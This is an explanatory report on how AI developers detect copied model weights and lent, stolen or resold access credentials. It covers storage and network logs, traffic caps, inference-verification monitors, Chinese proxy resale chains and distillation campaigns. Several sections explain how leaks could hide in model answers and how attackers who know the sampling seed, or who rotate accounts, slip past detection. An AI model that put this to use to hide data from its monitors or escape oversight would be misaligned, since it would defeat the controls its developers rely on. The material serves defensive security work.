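# Detecting and governing undocumented transfers of AI model weights and access credentials

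## What an unrecorded transfer is and what traces it leaves

Companies that build AI models have to protect the model weights, which are stored as a very large file of numbers, and the passwords, keys and permissions that let people use the model or reach that file. Both are easy to copy and can change hands without a contract, licence or log entry. Detecting such a transfer takes some computer security, some statistics and a fair amount of ordinary investigation, and deciding how to respond is partly a legal matter.

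The numbers in the file are the model's weights. A developer starts with a network of simple arithmetic operations, runs text or other data through it, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the outputs become useful. A 2024 report by RAND, the American research institute, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Weights take a great deal of money, data and computing power to produce but almost none to copy, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

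Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called "open-weight". Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access to those models. The customer's software sends a question to the server along with an access credential, which shows that the request comes from a paying customer, and the server sends back an answer. An access credential is any key, token, account or cloud permission that lets its holder use a model or reach its files.

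An unrecorded transfer is a handover of weights or credentials for which no contract, licence or log entry is available to the investigator. The same transfer can therefore be unrecorded for a regulator but documented in a company's own files. Perhaps nobody made a record, or somebody deleted it or is withholding it.

A derived model is one made by changing another model's weights, whether by training further on new data, merging them with the weights of a related model, compressing them so that each number takes up less space, or editing them directly. Distillation is easy to confuse with this, but it transfers no weights. Someone sends a model a large number of prompts, saves the answers, and trains a second model on them to answer in the same way. The second model's weights can be entirely different from the first's. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based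 Attacks Targeting AI Companies* describes the second model as the less capable of the two.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission. In a joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies regard this as the core of those companies' development strategy and date the campaigns from 2024. If the accusation is right, the campaigns moved a great deal of capability from American firms to Chinese ones without transferring any weights.

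### Three ways to pass a model on

The recipient ends up with something quite different in each case.

1. Copying the file. The recipient can now run the model offline, retrain it, remove its safety training and make more copies. The owner cannot see any of this and cannot take the file back.
2. Giving remote use of a hosted model. The weights stay on the giver's servers and the recipient sends prompts. The giver might set up a private connection with no bill, no usage limit and no safety filter, and can switch it off at any time. The recipient keeps only the answers, though with enough of them distillation becomes possible.
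3. Passing on a credential. Its value depends on what it opens. A customer's key gives remote use up to the limits of that customer's account (which is why people resell accounts). An engineer's cloud permission may open the storage where the weights sit, and then the recipient can go on to copy the file.

Encryption complicates the first and third cases. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls, recommends that owners encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and restrict access by role. An encrypted file is useless without the decryption key, so a complete handover may involve sending the file and the key by different routes, possibly months apart. An investigator who finds only one of these transfers may think it harmless.

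### How big the thing is

Much of the detection work depends on weights being large. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, takes up 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Transferring it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. Compressing the weights to 4 bits per parameter divides the file size and transfer times by four, but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

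| Line speed | 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 0.5 TB (4 bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |

These times assume a single line that carries nothing else, and neither assumption is safe. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has broken into 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server, which even a 1-megabit-per-second line carries in under half an hour. A low transfer rate on any one machine therefore gives little assurance that the weights are safe.

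An attacker can also hide a transfer in ordinary business traffic. Companies that serve models already send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. In their example, a 1-terabyte model leaks in about a day if the servers send 1,000 gigabytes of traffic daily and nobody checks it. In their classification, a very fast leak ends before anyone can react, one that lasts days or weeks gives a security team time to step in, and one that lasts many months may deliver a model that is no longer worth much. These calculations don't apply to someone who carries the weights out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes.

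A credential such as an access key is typically a few dozen characters long. At 50 characters, it is about 40 billion times smaller than the 2-terabyte file, so an alarm for large transfers will never detect it. One person can also read it aloud to another over the telephone.

### Four kinds of giver

The same file can go to the same recipient for very different reasons, and the evidence an investigator can get depends largely on who sent it.

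In a theft, an outsider breaks in. The owner is a victim with every reason to help, and still controls any logs the intruder failed to alter, though logs usually catch only some of what an intruder does. A mild example came in October 2026, when AI agents run by Cathedral, an AI security startup, broke into Anthropic's systems in under 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that nobody had accessed source code or weights, and that its monitoring had flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it.

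An insider is an employee or contractor who already has legitimate access. The logs may be complete and look normal because opening the file is part of the person's job, so the investigator has to ask whether the person had a reason to open it that day. On 13 October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express reports that a court filing also describes him using an internal AI tool to look up documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him. The charge is so far unproven and concerns a recorder, not weights, but the case gives a fair idea of the evidence an insider investigation has to work with, which here includes a device, a search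 history and a relationship.

A firm's leaders can also hand the model over knowingly. This is the hardest of the four to investigate from inside, since the security staff report to the people who did it. Leaders can approve the copy, describe it as a backup, or tell someone not to log it. Such a transfer isn't exfiltration, which means moving weights out of the owner's systems without the owner's permission. Most security planning assumes that the owner wants to keep the weights in. Rinberg and colleagues summarise a widely used scale with five levels of protection, which runs from a system that can likely stop amateurs, through one that can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, to one that might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable cyber institutions. Every level makes the same assumption about the owner, so a chief executive could still give the model away at a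 company that met the highest level.

Finally, a state might hold weights because it bought, seized or stole them, or ordered a domestic firm to supply them, and it might then pass them to a favoured company or an ally. If it stole them, investigators have two transfers to trace, the theft and the handover, and the victim's logs will cover only the theft. Governments can also classify the paperwork and forbid the participants to talk.

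### Where evidence survives without a document

Investigators can look for traces of an unrecorded transfer in four places. The first is the channel the weights or keys moved through, such as a network line, storage system or physical drive. The second is the account, or identity, that somebody used, including its logins, locations, volume of use and bills. The third is the recipient's model, which may resemble the original in its weights or its behaviour. The fourth is people and outside observation, which includes witnesses, private messages, purchases of computing equipment and information collected by intelligence agencies. The table gives distillation its own row because investigators often have to distinguish it from copying.

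| Act | Channel | Account | Recipient's model | People and outside observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Large outgoing transfer, odd reads from storage, an unexplained drive | The login or permission that opened the file | Identical or closely related weights | Colleagues who knew; a strong model from a firm without the computing power to train it |
| Giving remote use | Prompt-and-answer traffic much like any customer's | Heavy use that no contract or bill explains | Nothing, unless the recipient trains on the answers | Staff on either side; a product that depends on somebody else's servers |
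| Passing on a credential | Almost nothing at the moment of handover | Later logins from new places, devices or hours | Nothing from the key itself | Messages, payments, the person who heard the key |
| Distilling from outputs | Many prompts and long answers | High, patterned use, perhaps across many accounts | Similar behaviour, different weights | Stored collections of another model's answers |

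The empty cells are as useful as the full ones. Someone who suspects that a firm has lent out a key will learn nothing by examining the borrower's model, however good the test. Someone who suspects a copied file but has no access to the owner's network may still be able to test the recipient's model years later, long after the network logs have gone. (Further training can blur the resemblance.)

Every entry also has innocent explanations. Companies make backups, employees travel, and two firms that build on the same published model will have related weights even if neither took anything from the other. This last case is common. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Because lawful copies are so hard to track, similarity between two models cannot by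 itself establish a secret transfer.

### The Llama leak of 2023

The best-known case of model weights spreading beyond their licence began with a documented release. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of four language models with roughly 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights case by case to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest model is about 130 gigabytes and takes about 17 minutes to download on a 1-gigabit line.

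Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but they had already spread widely. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop, and many derived models followed. Meta knew whom it had approved but had no record of who received the file after that, and people who got it from the link had signed nothing. The leak was public, and many who built on the weights willingly named them, whereas a firm that received a closed model in secret would have strong reason not to name it.

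### Whether anyone has confirmed a secret handover

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of closed frontier weights passing without a record between firms, or between a firm and a state. (The Miqu model, an older Mistral model that a customer's employee put online in 2024, was a leak to the public.) Few thefts of weights are publicly known either. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French, contrasts them with the many reported cases of distillation. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. That he had to ask suggests how little is public. His request would also miss a willing handover,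 because a company whose leaders gave the model away would have no illegal attempt to report.

The lack of public reports is probably weak evidence that no secret transfer has occurred. A competent one produces no announcement, and the victim may never find out. Some of what governments know is also unavailable to the public. The House Committee on Homeland Security attached a classified annex to its report, and the published table of contents doesn't show whether the annex deals with weights. But if a stolen frontier model were sold to the public, anyone with an account, including its original developer, could compare it with the original. The lack of reports is therefore modest evidence against a copy in wide commercial use, and almost no evidence against one used by a few dozen people in a government laboratory.

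## Checking whether weights have left the building

An owner who suspects that somebody has copied a model's weights can start with its own records. A practical order is to check who could read the files, who did read them, whether anything of the right size left the network, and whether a copy could have left some other way. Many of the controls that make it possible to answer these questions come from the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed the minimum measures for each level. The table lists the measures that would help detect or block copying.

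| Level | Meant to stop | Relevant measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of who accessed the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers; a log of every sensitive interaction; monitoring of copies across the network |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by more than one person; automated alerts for odd behaviour; sweeps for unauthorised devices; decoys |
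| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | A limit on output rate built into hardware; logs protected by hardware; no devices near the machines |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone |

RAND offered the lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5.

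### Who opened the files

A list of everyone and everything that can read the weights has to include backup software, the programs that load the model onto serving machines, and administrators who can grant themselves permission, as well as research staff. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile. RAND proposes to ease the dispute by giving people restricted software that lets them run and study the model but not copy the weights.

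Storage logs typically record which account read which file, and when. The entries worth investigating are reads of the whole weights file when no training run started and no server loaded the model. The owner can also leave a fake weights file that no legitimate program uses, so that any attempt to open it is suspicious. Checksums, which RAND's later catalogue of controls recommends for verifying weights, can't detect copying because they only reveal changes to a file, and copying doesn't change it.

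Network logs record how much data each machine sent and where. Encryption hides the content of a transfer but not its volume, so an investigator can look for a large read followed by a large upload, though someone may have compressed the file or sent it in pieces over several weeks. Rinberg and colleagues describe two routes that would produce a confusing trail. A developer with valid credentials could upload a full copy to outside cloud storage, and a training job on shared machines could leave weights in a folder that other users can read.

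The investigator also needs the logs from the backup and key-management systems, because an attacker who copies an encrypted backup then has to steal only a small key to read it. A request for a decryption key when nobody was restoring a backup is a good lead.

### Slowing the copy down

Egress bandwidth controls, which cap outgoing traffic, slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A fast connection can transfer a 2-terabyte model in an afternoon. If the owner limits the machines that hold it to 10 gigabytes of outgoing data a day, the same transfer takes 200 days, and the security team has that long to notice it.

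Anthropic said in May 2025, when it launched its Claude Opus 4 model, that it had put preliminary controls of this kind in place. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a leak. The company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker would struggle to steal the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network. Setting a limit also forced the company to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it found useful in itself.

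RAND's experts heatedly debated whether caps are worth the trouble. Some called them extremely useful and said they hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. Anthropic's experience doesn't settle the question because the company published neither its limit nor any test of it.

The cap was one of more than 100 controls that Anthropic adopted together, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Other companies' progress is harder to judge. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few doing some of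 level 4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no public source gives the answer.

### Drives and snapshots

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. RAND's measures against portable drives get stricter with each security level, from routine sweeps for unauthorised devices, to a ban on devices near the machines, to rules that would stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. If the owner had no such measures, an investigator can still search computer logs for newly attached drives, review badge and camera records from the night of the suspected copying, and check whether any disks listed as faulty in the inventory are missing.

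Cloud snapshots are easier to overlook. A snapshot is a copy of a disk at one moment, and companies routinely make them as backups. An administrator can usually share one with another customer of the same cloud provider. The data then stays inside the provider's network and never passes the point where the owner measures outgoing traffic. The owner can search the provider's log of administrative commands for snapshots shared with accounts it doesn't recognise.

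The controls for weights in RAND's later catalogue don't include snapshots or traffic caps. The catalogue recommends that owners back up the weights regularly, which is sensible, but each backup is another copy to track.

### Recomputing the answers

The answers a company sends to customers are the one channel it can't close if it wants to sell access to a model. An attacker could hide weights in those answers, and a cap strict enough to stop the leak would also cut off paying customers. Simple filters can catch answers that look strange, but a capable attacker can make them look normal.

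Inference verification checks a model's answers by recomputing a sample of them on a machine the owner trusts. Rinberg and colleagues set the problem up as a game. The attacker controls the serving machine and receives a random string of n bits, which stands in for the weights. The attacker tries to send the string to an accomplice outside through the model's answer, and a warden decides whether to flag that answer. The attacker wins if the warden lets the answer through and the accomplice recovers every bit. A warden's rule is "(α, ε)-exfiltration secure" if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker can win with probability greater than 2⁻ⁿ + ε, where 2⁻ⁿ is the probability of guessing the string blindly.

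The warden has an advantage because a model's output is largely predictable. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and sampling software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A starting number called the seed determines the random picks, so the same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer.

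The owner therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and code. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample, and the security team investigates any large discrepancies. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it did, because the server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. The sample doesn't have to be large either. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100.

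### Why honest machines disagree

Recomputation doesn't reproduce every answer exactly, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but add far more numbers, and the order can depend on how many other requests the machine is handling. This slightly changes the probabilities of the tokens, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, the software may pick a different one the second time.

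Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to see how often its answers varied. About 95% of the points that the answers passed through had only one continuation, and most of the rest had two. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, running on hardware the researchers controlled, had a single continuation at 99.8% of points.

If the owner treated every mismatch as an attack, the false alarms would be endless. The verifier needs to know how likely it is that an honest machine with this seed would have sent this token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that likelihood in two ways, to suit two kinds of sampling software:

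- Token-IPT-DiFR is for software that lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the token under a random point. The estimator draws a bell curve around that point to represent rounding noise, and measures how much of the curve lies over the token that the server sent.
- Token-DiFR is for software that adds a random bonus to each token's score and picks the highest total. The estimator regenerates the bonuses from the seed, then works out how likely it is that noise lifted the sent token into first place.

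The experiments use only Token-DiFR, because the serving program they ran, vLLM, works by adding bonuses.

### Setting the threshold

The verifier flags a token if its estimated likelihood falls below a threshold, which the owner sets by scoring honest traffic. A stricter threshold flags more honest tokens but leaves less room for hidden data. If only one token would pass at a given position in the answer, that position can't carry hidden data, and if two would pass, it can carry at most one bit. With no check, any token in the model's vocabulary could be used, so each position could carry about 16 bits.

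In tests on the largest model, the likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the most suspicious score possible. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the token's rank in the model's raw scores before any randomness is applied. They labeled an unlikely token "suspicious" if it ranked high and "dangerous" if it ranked low. This reduced false alarms for the same limit on leakage.

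The researchers tested four open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. With the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity to leak data. A leak that would have taken a day would therefore take more than 200 days. The researchers calculated this upper limit from the tokens their verifier would accept, without running an actual leak, and they expect real attackers to fall well short of it.

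The false-positive rate for this result is unclear. The paper's abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If errors are independent, a 1% rate per token would flag at least one token in almost every honest 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would do so in about one in 20.

The guarantee also assumes that the logs are complete and nobody has tampered with them, that the attacker can't choose the seeds or predict which answers the owner will check, and that the verification server is secure. The method doesn't cover stolen hardware or signals sent through the timing of answers. The largest model tested is far smaller than the trillion-parameter model whose 2-terabyte file thieves would most want. The method is still a reasonable idea, especially as it also catches ordinary bugs, but a company that relied on it alone would leave most ways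 of stealing weights unguarded.

### Checking after every answer

Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine many weak signals into one alarm. This is difficult because false alarms accumulate. A 1% false-positive rate is fine for a test that is run once, but if the test is run every day for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 97%. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms, but it might never detect a patient attacker who leaves only a little evidence in each answer.

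*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, an October 2026 workshop paper by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, offers a test that the owner can check after every answer, indefinitely, with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. (Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.) The test uses a statistical tool called an e-process, which works like a series of bets that the server is dishonest.

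The owner first collects answers while it knows the server is honest, and uses them to put an upper limit, q, on how often an honest answer contains a given kind of mismatch. The monitor then starts with a balance of 1. After each new answer it multiplies the balance by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. The monitor has to choose λ from earlier answers only, before it sees the new one.

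Suppose q is 0.2 and λ is 2.5. Then a mismatch triples the balance and a clean answer halves it. If the server is honest and mismatches turn up in 20% of answers, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the monitor can't expect to make money. But if mismatches turn up in 60% of answers, the balance typically passes 200 after about 14 answers.

The alarm goes off when the balance reaches 200 times its starting value. By Ville's inequality, a bettor with no edge has at most a 1 in 200 chance of reaching that balance, however long the betting continues. That accounts for half of the 1%. The other half covers the risk that the owner set q too low because of an unlucky sample. The real monitor runs seven of these bets at once and averages their balances. Each bet ignores mismatches below a different size, because rounding errors can easily cause a switch between two almost equal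 tokens but seldom between two that were far apart.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the seed. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every attacker's stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. No honest stream set it off. This is encouraging, but the researchers made all the streams for each setting by resampling the same 250 answers, which provides much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials.

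An attacker who knows the seed can make hidden data look more like ordinary rounding errors. The monitor still caught every stream from Qwen3-32B that leaked about 0.026 bits per token. It caught none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at any rate tested, up to about 0.03 bits per token. That model's answers contain more large mismatches even without hidden data.

How much those misses matter depends on what is leaking. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 500 trillion tokens. If a token takes up about four bytes, that is nearly six years of output for a provider sending 1,000 gigabytes a day, even if every answer carried hidden data. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 20 answers of 500 tokens each, and someone who already had an encrypted backup of the weights would need only that key to decrypt it.

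Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also compared their monitor with a rule based on the earlier classifier, which raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. That rule flagged nearly every honest stream and missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed such a rule, so the comparison is a little unfair to them, but it shows that scoring well on single tokens isn't enough to make a classifier usable as an alarm.

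The owner has to calibrate the new test during a period when it is sure that the server isn't leaking weights. If a leak has already begun by then, the monitor will treat it as normal. The owner may have to recalibrate when it changes the model or hardware, or when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

### The same checks against four kinds of giver

All of these checks work best against an outsider. They get weaker as the giver gains authority over the systems that do the checking.

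| Check | Outside thief | Insider | Firm's leaders | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists and storage logs | Good, unless the thief altered them | The read may look like routine work | Record an approved copy, or nothing | Good against a break-in; an ordered handover may look approved |
| Cap on outgoing traffic | Good against bulk copying | Good, unless the insider knows an exempt route | Leaders can raise it | No use if the state takes the hardware |
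| Device and snapshot controls | Mostly useful for snapshots | Often the best chance | Leaders can grant an exception | Can't refuse a lawful seizure |
| Inference verification | Built for this case | Works if the insider can't touch the verifier | No reason to hide data in answers | Useful against hacking only |

A state that breaks in to steal model weights is like any other outside thief, except that it has a larger budget. If the state instead orders the firm to hand over the model, the firm's logs may be accurate, but staff may not be free to discuss them.

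Against an insider, requiring two people to approve access is probably more useful than any of the statistics, because a second person then knows about each approved request. It does much less against the firm's leaders, because both people may work for them. RAND's level 4 list touches on this problem by calling for the owner to vet investors and others in positions of influence, and for the security team to have the power to refuse to compromise security for other interests. But few security teams could keep refusing a determined chief executive for long.

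Better logs don't solve the problem either. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a short mathematical summary of every record on many separate systems, so that deleting or changing a record creates a mismatch. That would make it harder for an insider who controls one or two of those systems to hide their tampering. But the firm's leaders control all of them, and the method can't reveal a record that nobody made. Clean internal logs are therefore decent evidence against a theft but very weak evidence against a handover by the leaders, unless someone outside the firm, such as its cloud provider, holds logs that match.

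## Finding credentials that have been lent, shared or resold

Anyone with a working credential can use a model without accessing its weights, and checks on files and network traffic won't detect it. In April 2026 a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Bloomberg reported that the group met in a private online forum and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member had permissions through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group used these permissions and guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had labelled earlier models.

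Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no evidence that the access went beyond those systems. The public learned of the case because someone showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The group with access had reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, to avoid attention. Such use is hard to detect because the activity of an account that stays within its limits and requests nothing dangerous looks much like a contractor's ordinary work.

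### Stolen, lent, resold or given away

A provider's server can check that a credential is valid, but not how the user got it. To find that out, an investigator has to look at how the account was used and talk to the people connected with it.

| How the credential moved | What the account may show | Innocent explanation | Who might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen | A sudden change of network or type of work | A new office or project | The holder, who wants it cancelled |
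| Lent | Two styles of use, sometimes at the same moment | Travel, a second device | Colleagues; the lender and borrower may keep quiet |
| Resold | Use near the limit at all hours, on unrelated subjects | A company routing its staff through one server | Customers of the reseller |
| Given by the provider's leaders | No bill, raised limits, safety filters off | A free research or testing account | Finance staff, the cloud provider |

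Theft is usually the easiest of these to confirm, since the rightful holder sees a bill for work they didn't do, but it can still take a while. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys during break-ins at several companies and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A member of the same collective downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code, which doesn't require breaking into the owner's network.

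The provider can look for lent credentials by comparing an account's current activity with its past activity. If somebody logs in from Toronto and then from Singapore an hour later, either two people are using the account or one person is using software that disguises their location. Two sessions doing unrelated work at the same time, week after week, are better evidence. The provider can also make lending harder by tying each permission to a named person and a registered device, so that the lender has to hand over the device too.

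If the provider's own leaders gave the access away, looking for unusual logins may not reveal it, because the recipient has a properly created account. An investigator can instead list every account with heavy use, raised limits or disabled filters, and ask the finance department for the matching contracts. Some of these accounts will belong to legitimate testers. An executive could also invent a research agreement, in which case the investigator would have to check whether the research exists.

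### How the resale market works

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its models in China, but developers there use them through proxy services known as transfer stations. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes how these work. The customer changes a setting so that their software sends requests to the proxy instead of Anthropic, and pays through a Chinese payment app. The proxy forwards each request from a server abroad, using one of its own accounts, and returns the answer, so Anthropic sees the proxy's network address instead of the customer's.

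Legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter do much the same technical job as transfer stations, but under open agreements with the model providers. Transfer stations exist to get around the providers' restrictions, and they depend on a chain of other businesses. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and technicians study Anthropic's software to learn when its detection methods have changed. The transfer station rotates through the accounts before anyone flags them. Its customers include individual developers, companies, and smaller resellers.

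Banning one operator changes little because few participants run more than one or two links of this chain. The account merchants still have accounts to sell, and the customers still want Claude. According to Qian, suppliers can set up a replacement proxy within hours.

Resellers usually charge 1 yuan (about 14 cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens. They can charge so little partly because they collect free sign-up credits, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit education discounts, and divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Some also use accounts bought with stolen cards, though nobody knows how many. An investigator who finds an account in a proxy's pool therefore still has to determine whether it got there through sharing, resale or theft.

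Several Chinese developers told Qian or said publicly that the real profit comes from selling customers' prompts and the models' answers, which other companies can use as training data. Qian could not verify that operators do this systematically. There is some support in Anthropic's September report, where the company alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese company, trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors, and that another, MiniMax, ran its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models. This suggests that MiniMax ran it to collect training data, although it might have offered only those models because they were the most popular.

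### Buyers don't always get the model they paid for

A proxy can take payment for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one. Researchers at CISPA, a German information security centre, audited 17 proxies and found widespread model swapping, Qian reports. On a medical benchmark, access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37.00%, while Google's official service scored 83.82%. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, but a low score doesn't show which model answered, so identifying it requires a test of the model itself.

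An advertisement for cheap access to a restricted model is weak evidence that the seller has a credential for it. The provider can check by buying access through the seller's proxy, sending a prompt that contains a random phrase nobody else would write, and searching its own logs for the phrase. A match identifies the account that carried the request. If the phrase isn't in the logs, the proxy may have substituted another model or sent the request through a cloud company whose logs the provider can't see. One purchase exposes only the account in use at that moment, so the provider would have to repeat the test as the proxy rotates accounts.

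### Signals from a single account

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommends that providers compare each account's use with its subscription. For example, if individual subscribers on a $200 plan rarely use more than $1,000 worth of tokens a month at pay-as-you-go prices, an account that uses $5,000 worth every month probably has several people or a program behind it. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, and this comparison should detect such sharing.

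They also recommend looking for new accounts that go straight to maximum use. Most people start slowly, but a reseller who expects a ban wants to use the account as much as possible before then. A company that has just moved a busy product from another provider would look the same for the first week, so the provider should ask the customer about the heavy use before banning the account.

Both signals depend on volume, so a reseller can avoid them by spreading the same work over more accounts. Some figures in the 2026 reports can be used to work out how thinly the traffic was spread. Anthropic's September report gives numbers for Alibaba, Moonshot (the company behind the Kimi models) and Xiaomi. OpenAI's figures come from a July campaign that it partly blames on Moonshot, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

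| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts or users | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba on Claude, peak day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 857 |
| Xiaomi on Claude, 20 days | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot relaying customers to Claude, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Campaign on OpenAI models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | About 2 |

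An account that sends 857 requests a day is sending one every 100 seconds, day and night. A developer running automated coding tools might reach that on a busy day, but thousands of accounts averaging it would stand out. The OpenAI users sent about 4 requests each over the two days, which no sensible volume limit would catch. (OpenAI counted only requests that matched an extraction pattern, so the same users may have sent many others.)

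### Comparing accounts with one another

To find a campaign spread this thinly, the provider has to look for connections between accounts. It can link accounts that share a payment card, a network address, a device or an unusual prompt, then look for dense clusters and add up the use within each one. If a cluster of 4,000 users sends 16,000 requests that all try the same trick, that is worth investigating, even though four requests from one user would mean nothing.

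Anthropic used evidence of this kind in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its February report on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. In other traffic, variations on one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The prompt was harmless and a real analyst might well write it, so the evidence was its repetition.

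Any one link between accounts can be a coincidence. Students at a university share a network, an employer may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card, and popular coding tools send the same standing instructions for every user. Suppose 1% of innocent pairs of accounts share a network and 1% share standing instructions, independently of each other. Then 1 pair in 10,000 shares both. Because 4,000 accounts make about 8 million pairs, about 800 pairs would match on both by chance. The provider needs several independent links, or a very unusual one, before it can treat a cluster as one operation.

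The search also needs a starting point that won't bring in unrelated users. After OpenAI found the 4,000 users, it looked for similar prompts elsewhere and found more than 15,000 users sending them, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI said it was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. Independent security researchers were also testing similar attacks on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, when the campaign began, and a search for matching prompts could easily pick up people like them.

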